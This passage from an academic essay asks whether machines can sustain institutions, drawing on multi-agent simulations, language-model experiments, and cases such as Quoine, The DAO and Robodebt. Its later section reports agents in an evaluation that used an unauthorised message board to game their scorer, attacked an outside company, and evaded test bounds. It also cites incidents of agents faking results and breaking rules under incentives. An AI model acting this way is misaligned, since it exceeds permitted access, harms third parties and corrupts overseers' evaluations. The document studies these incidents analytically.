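Copperhollow looks much more like an institution that runs independently of its members than one they sustain. Its duties remained even when every inhabitant's process had terminated. The inhabitants supplied water and ore, but the ledger program determined what counted as work. Marsden and colleagues compare their project with an experiment by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, who replaced human traders with programs that made random bids. Under the same market rules, most goods still went to the buyers who valued them most.

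The ledger also had the advantage, which few real institutions share, of being in the same computer as the ore it recorded, so it could check directly whether a load existed. The tribunal had to infer what had happened from marks and beliefs, and without the extra rule it often blamed the innocent. The loan fund's clerk has the same problem when forty payments arrive late, because the fund's ledger shows the dates but not the network failure. An institution can be completely reliable about its own records and still treat people unjustly because it fails to find out other facts.

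The researchers repaired the tribunal because they could see from the simulation's true history that it was accusing the innocent, and they thought this was worth fixing. None of the inhabitants had complained, and the tribunal's measures did not reveal the problem. A more elaborate program could have compared verdicts with later evidence and suggested a new rule, but someone would still have had to decide that false accusations were worse than unexplained collapses.

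It is also unclear whether the inhabitants had duties in Searle's sense. The one that tried more than 800 times to deliver the same ore was not treating the ledger's answer as a reason to do anything. The panel did better, since it read its duties in the institution's records and carried them out, but it could have been treating them as just another instruction in its input. On Guala's view, the pattern of behaviour may be enough for the settlement to have had working duties, regardless of how its inhabitants understood them.

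To test whether agents can sustain an institution themselves, researchers would have to put some of them in charge of the ledger, let them change its rules, and give them something to gain by bending those rules.

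## Experiments with agents that learn, including language models

Copperhollow's designers wrote its rules and gave its inhabitants their duties. Agents that learn can acquire rules, and possibly motives, that nobody wrote into them. Researchers have trained small neural networks in simulated worlds and had language models play games that involve naming, sharing and punishing. Whether the results are evidence about motives depends on what counts as a motive.

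### What could count as a motive

One candidate for a motive of the agent's own is the reward used in training. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that earned points. The points explain the agent's behaviour whether or not it wants them, just as offspring explain a butterfly's behaviour whether or not it wants offspring. A second candidate is a goal in the prompt, such as "maximise your points", but this comes from an instruction, so it is not independent motivation. A language model might also have stable preferences that no prompt mentions and no designer chose.

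*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the main evidence for such preferences. The researchers had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models had fewer cycles and answered more consistently when the wording changed. A utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, also predicted their choices better.

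Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the choices more systematically and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models. More capable models did not seem to be more coherent, though models were less incoherent when they had time to reason. The findings are partly compatible, since large models could have fewer preference cycles than small ones and still be far from consistent. Human writing contains many shared rankings, such as saving ten people being better than saving one, so a model that imitates it well would look fairly coherent. A model's answers about imaginary outcomes may also have no effect on how it handles a loan application.

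*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a preference for helping that did affect behaviour. Agents took up requests that other agents had posted in a shared channel, even when this bypassed the intended workflow. Their own tasks did not call for this help. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents to edit only the resources that their own task required. The favours stopped completely, and the agents who controlled the resources still completed all their own tasks.

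*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far a norm itself motivates an agent by how much the agent's compliance depends on outside reward. A clerk that stops refusing second loans when approvals start to earn a bonus would score badly, but the coded clerk would get a perfect score because no bonus can influence it. The measure is therefore informative only about agents whose behaviour rewards can change.

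### The useless taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents by reward alone. Groups of eight, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered berries of 24 colours on a small grid. Each berry gave 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. Agents could also fire a beam at one another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

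Without any rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came so long after the meal. In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it looked a different colour to the others, and any agent that hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In a third condition, one harmless berry was also taboo.

If p is the chance that a target has broken a taboo, firing pays on average when:

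15p − 20(1 − p) > 0, or p > 4/7

The agents therefore had a reason to aim carefully. They first stopped shooting at innocent agents, then got better at hitting offenders, and finally learned to avoid the taboo berries.

The useless taboo helped the agents avoid the poison throughout training. In the third and fourth tenths of training, groups with it also collected significantly more points, even though every successful punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points. Köster and colleagues think that a second taboo gave the agents more chances to practise punishing offenders. The gain in total points disappeared later, but accurate punishment remained more stable, while some populations with only the useful taboo went back to shooting at everyone.

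These agents learned to conform and to enforce without having read any human text, so imitation of it cannot explain the result. But the environment's rules fixed which berries were taboo, marked offenders and rewarded punishers. Because punishing was rewarded, the loan fund's problem of getting punishers to punish never arose. There is also no sign that the agents treated the taboo as more than a risk of losing reward. A berry worth 4 is not worth eating if the chance of losing 35 for eating it is above 4/35, or about 11%.

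### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly drawn agents each picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its own points and listed its last five interactions, but did not mention that there was a group.

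With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Flint Ashery and colleagues studied how this happened in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. If two agents failed and immediately met again, both would usually switch and fail again, so agreement depended on meeting others with different histories. These histories also produced a bias toward M. The agents chose it 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is not significantly different from half, but 56.3% of the time by their third.

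The researchers then added committed agents that always used the other letter. In one case, these agents overturned the convention when they made up only 2% of the group, but in another they had to make up 67%. Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave two reasons for doubting that the conventions were spontaneous. The simulation's code reduced an agent's options to the last letter that had matched, which made repeating it trivial. The models' training data also probably included descriptions of such games. They described the game ten times to each of fourteen models. Most models correctly identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the right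 strategy, though fewer correctly predicted how the group would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models they queried always assumed a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. They add that a small minority could not overturn a convention if the agents were only reproducing a known outcome.

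This is a good answer to the claim that the agents recited the outcome. It doesn't show where their habits came from, and they could easily have learned from human text to repeat what worked. But even if they did, the group agreed on one letter through its interactions. The agents conformed to a convention but didn't enforce it, since the game itself deducted points for mismatches. It is harder to say that they created a status, because the letters didn't name anything and an agent that chose Q guessed poorly but didn't wrong anyone.

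### Finding out whose rules count

A newcomer to an existing institution has to work out which rules are in force and whose announcements matter. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, tested this in a simulated village called Skymeadow, where chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The villagers are simple programs. In one experiment they all obey the same chieftain, in another they all ignore the only chieftain, and in both they criticise anyone who does otherwise. The newcomer is a language model instructed to be a good citizen.

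Some newcomers had an extra component, the normative module. Before a newcomer acted, the module checked whether the villagers would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It gave less weight to chieftains whose verdicts differed from the villagers'. For example, if each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, three would leave her with an eighth of her original weight.

Newcomers with the module picked the authoritative chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time and generally did better than those without it. When the only chieftain had no authority, the module's success depended on the number of villagers. A newcomer with the module often obeyed that chieftain when there was one villager, but almost never when there were five. A newcomer without the module kept picking the chieftain's fruit despite the criticism. The researchers ran each trial only three times and did not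 model what anyone gained from the harvest.

The villagers' behaviour gave the chieftain her status, and the newcomer learned to recognise that status. This is enough to make the newcomer one of Hart's sheeplike citizens but not an official, because its module only predicts who will complain.

GPT-4, the model in Skymeadow, was presumably trained on many texts about chiefs and villages. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (*Reading the Room*, 2026) therefore invented 48 arbitrary rules that were unlikely to appear in any training text, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer answers exam questions with two other agents, which share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message obeys the hidden rule. Otherwise they reply "No response", without explaining the mistake.

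Newcomers that could only remember earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a frontier model wrote their messages. Modules designed to look for a rule helped, though the results varied with the rule and the model. When the researchers gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied those too. In one case, the true rule was to include a certain symbol, but a module inferred that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

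Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside. To test whether the models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as beginning with a sonnet. The newcomers still copied these habits. With the strongest model in the module, correct answers and rule-following both fell by more than half. The word limit may have caused part of the fall, because it also left less room for reasoning.

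Imitating old human text cannot explain how the newcomers learned an invented rule, but imitating the agents around them explains much of it. Hart distinguished a group's rules from its habits by whether members criticise those who deviate. A newcomer that copies the sonnet, which is only a habit, along with the required symbol has not distinguished the two, so at best it is conforming to the rule rather than following it.

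Language models may also learn little from seeing others break a rule. In *NormGym* (2026), agents learned unfamiliar norms only from their own violations. Training them to predict which actions were permissible for themselves and others helped somewhat. In the loan fund, a member who learned this way would learn nothing from seeing someone else fined.

### Paying to enforce a rule

Enforcement was profitable in the berry game but costly in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of a language model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If all seven share a pot, a contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it gives. Each agent therefore does better by keeping its tokens, although everyone ends the round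 with 12 more tokens if all contribute fully than if nobody contributes.

Before contributing, each agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning institution had 20 more tokens to spend. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from another member. The prompt explained the game but did not give the agents a goal.

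| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds only. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o answer directly, while o3-mini and o1-mini reason at length first. The reasoning models generally contributed less, but o3-mini at its medium setting always chose the sanctioning institution. Two other versions of the reasoning models ran only once because of the expense. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

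The agents did enforce cooperation, mostly by rewarding it, and paid to do so without being instructed to want anything. Their reasons are less clear. One Llama agent's explanation was that contributing everything would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. Under the game's rules, it lost about 0.77 tokens for each one it contributed, unless rewards from others made up the difference. An o1-mini agent gave a textbook argument for free-riding. Both explanations could have come from human text. However, the models did not simply copy human players, since people punished more often than they rewarded.

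### Fishing, voting and expulsion

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives language-model agents a shared resource, such as a lake. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can take 10 units each per round indefinitely. If they take 15 each, the remaining 25 units grow to 50, and the agents empty the lake when they try to take 15 each again.

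According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, and most failures occurred because the models couldn't think through the long-term consequences. Each agent in *Theory of Scene*'s version is told to maximise its long-run harvest. That goal already gives the agents a reason to preserve the lake, so emptying it may show poor foresight more than a lack of motivation.

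Better reasoning has not reliably solved the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by coordinating. Leadership may help, since *PAVE* (2026) reports that groups of GPT-4 agents with an elected leader survived longer and did better than leaderless groups.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) goes further by letting the agents make the laws. Five agents choose how much to fish, discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. A law can penalise large catches, transfer fish between agents or expel a member. In the hardest setting, the lake cannot support all five through fishing alone. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing somebody, but almost never passed them. They expressed ethical concern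 throughout. The researchers found they could steer the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves or others.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to agents creating statuses. When a vote passes, a piece of text becomes a law, and a member can become an outsider. But the researchers had already built in the rule that a successful vote counts as enacting a law. The laws are also programs, so they can take effect without anyone choosing to obey them. We can't tell from the vote counts whether the reluctance to expel came from concern for the others, training against harmful answers, or the many human stories about overcrowded lifeboats.

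### The same rule under different pressures

If a rule motivates an agent, the agent should behave much the same when the surrounding incentives change. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this with twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant with instructions to care about cost and delivery. An environmental regulation covered the purchases, but the cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

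The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about fines. The small fine was 2,400 dollars and an audit was unlikely, so a buyer interested only in money would break the rule. The large fine was 7,200 dollars and an audit was likely. They ran each request 25 times. The table gives the percentage of certified purchases for six of the models.

| | Certificate required, no fine | Certificate required, small fine | Regulation only mentioned, no fine |
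|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

Gemini's results are the most striking. It always complied when there was no fine, usually broke the rule when the fine was small, and always complied when the fine was large. Simple deterrence cannot explain this, because the expected penalty was lowest when no fine was mentioned. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of daycare centres in which more parents came late after the centres began fining them, apparently because the parents saw the fine as a price. Gemini may have learned to treat fines this way from human text. It may also have taken the remark about unlikely audits as a hint that the company would not mind.

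Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, but the models broke rules less often than these figures suggest. One of the three wordings mentioned a state regulation without giving its requirements, and another made certification explicitly optional, so an assistant that bought the cheaper toner under that wording broke no rule. The clearest evidence comes from the wording that required a certificate, under which the small fine reduced compliance in seven of the twelve models, though only slightly in some.

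Other pressures also had large effects, although these tests included the vaguer wordings. When the regulation was only mentioned and the fine was small, a request that stressed an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked restored Qwen's compliance to 100% but left three models at zero. Telling Grok that another company had paid a fine raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. In *NormGym*, by contrast, agents learned nothing from others' violations, perhaps because they had to infer the rule from behaviour, whereas Okamoto and colleagues stated the fine in words.

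In 96% of the 6,743 non-compliant answers that the researchers classified, the assistant mentioned the regulation but still recommended an uncertified supplier. When an employee only asked the assistant to double-check, it often corrected a non-compliant answer and usually kept a compliant one.

Qwen and GPT-OSS behaved most like agents that follow a rule because it is the rule. But they could also have been weighing the gain from breaking the rule against a very large penalty. Baum and colleagues argue that a large enough gain would outweigh such a penalty even if the model were certain to be caught. Choosing the uncertified supplier always saved $2,400, so the experiment does not show whether either model would break the rule to save $240,000.

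Okamoto and colleagues mostly varied the assistant's circumstances and kept its basic instructions the same. The closest they came to changing its goal was adding a board policy that put cost first. When the regulation was only mentioned, this policy reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the fine. *TerraLingua* (2026) varies the goals directly. Its agents live in a simulated world, with prompts that either encourage them to create things, tell them they are free to choose their own goals, or add no motivational instruction. However, the study is about whether such societies keep producing new things, not whether their members follow rules.

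Combining the two designs would test the loan fund's clerk more directly. Researchers could give it the same rulebook every morning, but tell it to keep arrears low on the first day, tell it to make as many loans as possible on the second, and give it no goal on the third. If it refused second loans equally often on all three days, its compliance would not depend on the goal in its prompt. It could still depend on a goal acquired in training, which the researchers could not remove by changing the prompt.

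## Machines acting inside existing human institutions

Outside the laboratory, programs already make contracts and send people demands for money. Because people run the institutions where this happens, somebody usually complains when something goes wrong. A court or an inquiry may then have to decide whose knowledge or purpose lay behind what the program did.

### Trading at 250 times the price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns trades that programs made with each other, without human supervision, one night in April 2017. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the standing offers that kept trading going. On 13 April its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped making offers. Over the next six days the remaining offers ran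 low. The exchange's software calculated that two traders might be unable to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed, and it began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available.

The best price came from a trading firm called B2C2. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it would keep running if there were too few offers. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued on the grounds that completed orders were irreversible under Quoine's own terms.

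Quoine argued, among other things, that the contracts rested on a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about one of its terms and the other side knew. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place. Four of the five judges reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They therefore considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and in order to take advantage of the mistake.

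The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and his main aims were to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this. They also thought the two traders had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contracts, so the contracts stood.

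The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He said that any human trader who saw these prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 did realise it at 6.15 the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances at the time of the trades, and he would have let Quoine cancel them. The majority objected that both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, so a court should not add one afterwards.

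Mance's approach is closer to how a sensible human clerk would handle forty repayments delayed by a network failure. The majority's approach lets traders know their legal position, which also matters when a program may resell an asset within minutes of buying it. Both approaches depend on a human state of mind, but the judges disagreed about when to look for it.

The majority's method would work for the loan clerk written in a few dozen lines of code, because a judge could ask its author why she wrote them. It is harder to apply to the trained clerk, because nobody wrote the settings that produce its refusals, and to the language-model clerk, because it is usually not deterministic. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

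Quoine's ledger recorded a balance for each customer, but the coins Quoine held in storage did not have to match the total. The Singapore Court of Appeal compared this to a bank deposit, where the balance is what the bank owes. Smith similarly argues that the traces on a bank's disk represent money without being money. The programs changed the figures in the ledger, but Quoine owed B2C2 something because the law recognised a contract between programs as binding on their owners.

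### Whose act it is

Legislators can also decide in advance whose act a program's output counts as. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a text they can use for this, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). It binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human being reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what a program does. Without such an agreement, the act is attributed to the person who uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. So if the language-model clerk approved a strange loan, the approval would ordinarily be the fund's. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for establishing what a person knew or intended when a program acted for her, but left this to judges, who would have to answer much the same question as the judges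 in *Quoine*.

The guide to the Model Law describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, and its drafters avoided the word "decision" for what they do. This reflects a choice about how to allocate responsibility and is poor evidence about machines. The attribution rule has the form of a constitutive rule, in which a program's output counts as the user's act. Legislators could sensibly adopt it even if some programs had wills, just as the law can hold an employer to a contract that her employee made for private reasons.

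Under an optional article on surprises, one party may not rely on what the other's program did if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or ought to have known this. The trades of April 2017 seem to meet the first condition easily, since hardly anyone would expect to pay 250 times the going rate. The second would revive the disagreement between Mance and the majority, because somebody would have to decide what a firm ought to have known about trades it had not yet seen. Quoine's clause about irreversible orders might also count as an agreement to exclude the article. Businesses could reduce the uncertainty by writing their own terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer a working draft of such terms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute had not approved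 when they circulated it in May.

### The DAO

The founders of The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") tried to do without judges. The investment fund was a program on Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers keep in sync. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth about 150 million dollars. They would vote on which projects to finance, and the program would pay out the money. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any description of it in words.

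On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited the order in which the program carried out its steps. Suppose the loan fund's clerk pays a member the 100 euros in her account and only then reduces her balance to zero. If she submits a second request before the clerk updates her balance, it still shows 100 euros, so the clerk pays her again. By repeating this kind of trick, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth some 50 million dollars, into an offshoot of the fund. The code blocked withdrawals from the offshoot for about four weeks, which gave people time to debate what to do.

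In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said that he had used a feature the code provided, as the terms entitled him to do. Nobody confirmed who wrote the letter. Its argument resembles a union's defence of working to rule, and the terms do seem to support it. The DAO relied on regimentation alone, so a withdrawal that the code failed to block broke none of the fund's stated rules. People who called the withdrawal theft had to appeal to something outside the code, such as the common understanding that an investor could take out only her own share.

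Ethereum's developers offered a new version of the software that would move the fund's ether to an address where investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll that weighted votes by holdings, about 87% supported the change, although the owners of most ether did not vote. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted the new version, and the investors could get their money back.

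A minority refused and kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. They argued that the point of such a ledger was that nobody could rewrite it, not even a large majority with a good cause. They also argued that the investors had accepted the terms and the risk. If a majority could undo one transfer because it seemed unfair, a government could press for another reversal, or people with influential friends could obtain one. This argument is serious and doesn't depend on sympathy for the attacker. Somebody who lends money under strict rules has reason to worry if the borrowers can later vote to change those rules.

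But the minority could not rely on the code alone either. The computers would have processed either version equally well, and the old ledger survived because people chose to keep running it and others were willing to buy its coins. The two ledgers have the same history up to the split but record different owners for the 3.6 million ether after it. Each record of ownership holds among the people who accept that ledger, much as the "in context C" in Searle's formula would suggest.

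The DAO's code made payments without any motive, but it could not determine which set of records people would treat as Ethereum. That depended on the motives of investors who wanted their money back, developers who wanted to rescue the project, and a minority who cared enough about the principle to keep a less valuable currency.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software. People on certain welfare benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depended on those earnings. From 2015, the government compared their reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system spread the income from a longer period evenly across its fortnights and calculated a debt from that average.

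Suppose a student earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, or 26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads her 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned 1,000 in each fortnight on the benefit. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid 450 dollars each fortnight. The system would bill her for 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

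The division is correct, and the program followed its instructions. But the law based entitlement on what someone earned in each fortnight, which an average could not establish. The demands therefore resemble Smith's example of the murderer whom everybody takes to be the owner of a house. Officials treated the sums as debts, and many recipients believed them and paid, but the sums were not debts under the statute, a recognised criterion that should have prevailed.

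In approving a settlement over the Robodebt scheme in 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme had saved the government about 406 million dollars, but that running it, winding it back and repaying people had cost about 971 million, a net loss of about 565 million.

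Recipients had objected from the start, and by early 2017 many had complained publicly, often because they could not find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove that somebody owed money. The department neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked. Government lawyers had raised the same legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

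Two Federal Court cases finally pressured the government into changing the scheme. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, and the department withdrew it before the court could rule. Deanna Amato then challenged hers. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and a few days later it conceded in court that its demand to Amato was not valid. It announced refunds the next year.

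Ministers wanted savings, and the program had no motives of its own. The Royal Commission blamed ministers and officials for starting the scheme and keeping it going, but automation affected how much harm their decision did. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. An employee calculating a debt of 5,850 dollars for a student with no job might have asked whether the figure made sense. The program made no such check, and removing the employee had been part of the plan.

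Human motives were not enough to prevent the error. Some officials knew of the legal problem and said little, presumably because they wanted to please their superiors or keep their jobs. The recipients had the strongest reasons to object, but for nearly three years their objections got individual debts cancelled without changing the rule that produced them.

### The agents on the message board

In July 2026 a large group of language-model agents did something nobody had asked them to do during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and the test's designers had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

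About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to make the automatic scorer pass them without solving their tasks properly. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Those 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the board at the time, so the other 500 should not count as having refused, because they may have finished earlier.

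On one interpretation, the agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had given them, but went beyond its bounds. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or resources the agents could share. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. None of this suggests that they had a grievance against the company or a plan for its data beyond the test.

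But the agents had been told to exploit a specified weakness, and they pursued a good score instead, as one might expect from agents whose training had rewarded scores. Baum and colleagues' drivers make a similar substitution when they slow down only for the camera. The agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their tasks, but this did not stop them. Neither the rule nor an instruction to obey it set their tendency to seek scores by forbidden means. That tendency therefore literally meets the definition of independent motivation, even though the test supplied what they were seeking.

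Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to do this. This is the best evidence in the case for a motive that nobody had assigned, but there are other explanations. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. They may also have been imitating the many human stories in which teammates make sacrifices for one another, or treating the success of other copies of the same model as their own.

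The agents organised themselves to a surprising extent. One assigned work to others, who often passed parts of it on. They developed coordination norms with labels such as "owner", "hold" and "veto". If agents left a job alone because another agent was its owner, then ownership was close to a status that the agents created by recognising it. Guala would probably call this a small institution. Searle would also ask whether ignoring a veto wronged anyone, which we cannot learn by counting messages.

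The agents also acted on a rule that did not exist. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they warned newcomers to avoid information that might disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents' agreement did not make the check real, because whether a scorer contains one is a fact about the software. The position of "owner", by contrast, might have needed only their agreement to exist.

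The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but the reason an agent gives may not be what caused its behaviour. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would not show where a motive came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. To find the causes, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. They could then see, for example, whether the same model still took risks for the group when every task was solvable, or when its training had never rewarded a score.

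### Recognition, objection and repair

The message board is the only case here in which machines may have created a status for themselves, and it lasted a few days on computers that OpenAI owned. In every other case, status depended on people's recognition. Singapore's judges treated an exchange between two programs as a contract, and two groups of people each kept a different version of Ethereum. In Australia, recognising the statute meant denying that hundreds of thousands of recorded debts were debts.

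To repair a rule, somebody has to notice the error, care about it and be in a position where others will accept the correction. Objecting to the result was not enough in any of these cases. Quoine objected within a day and cancelled the trades, but it had no right to cancel them. The DAO's investors succeeded because enough people were willing to run different software. Carney was right about averaging in 2017 and had the authority to set aside the debts before him, but he had no power to stop the department from calculating more.

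Machines could take over some of this work, and noticing errors is probably the easiest part to automate. Quoine's system could have warned its staff that the outside prices had stopped arriving, but somebody had turned the warning off. A program could also have compared each Robodebt demand with the person's fortnightly payslips, where these existed, and reported how often the average was wrong. Whether a program could serve as a judge or minister depends on whether others accept its rulings, and nobody in these cases tried to give a program such a position.

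These cases are weak evidence about whether machines alone could sustain a society. The programs failed to correct themselves, but their designers had built them for institutions in which people would do the correcting, so the failures don't prove that programs designed to run their own courts would do as badly. B2C2's program presumably made many trades that nobody disputed, but that is little evidence that machines could keep order by themselves, because its owners could rely throughout on a court to hear any dispute.

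The selection of cases also exaggerates how often such systems go wrong, because trades at the going rate do not prompt lawsuits and accurate welfare payments do not prompt royal commissions. Investigators therefore learn much more about breakdowns in automated institutions than about their routine operation, when people may be making small corrections that nobody records.
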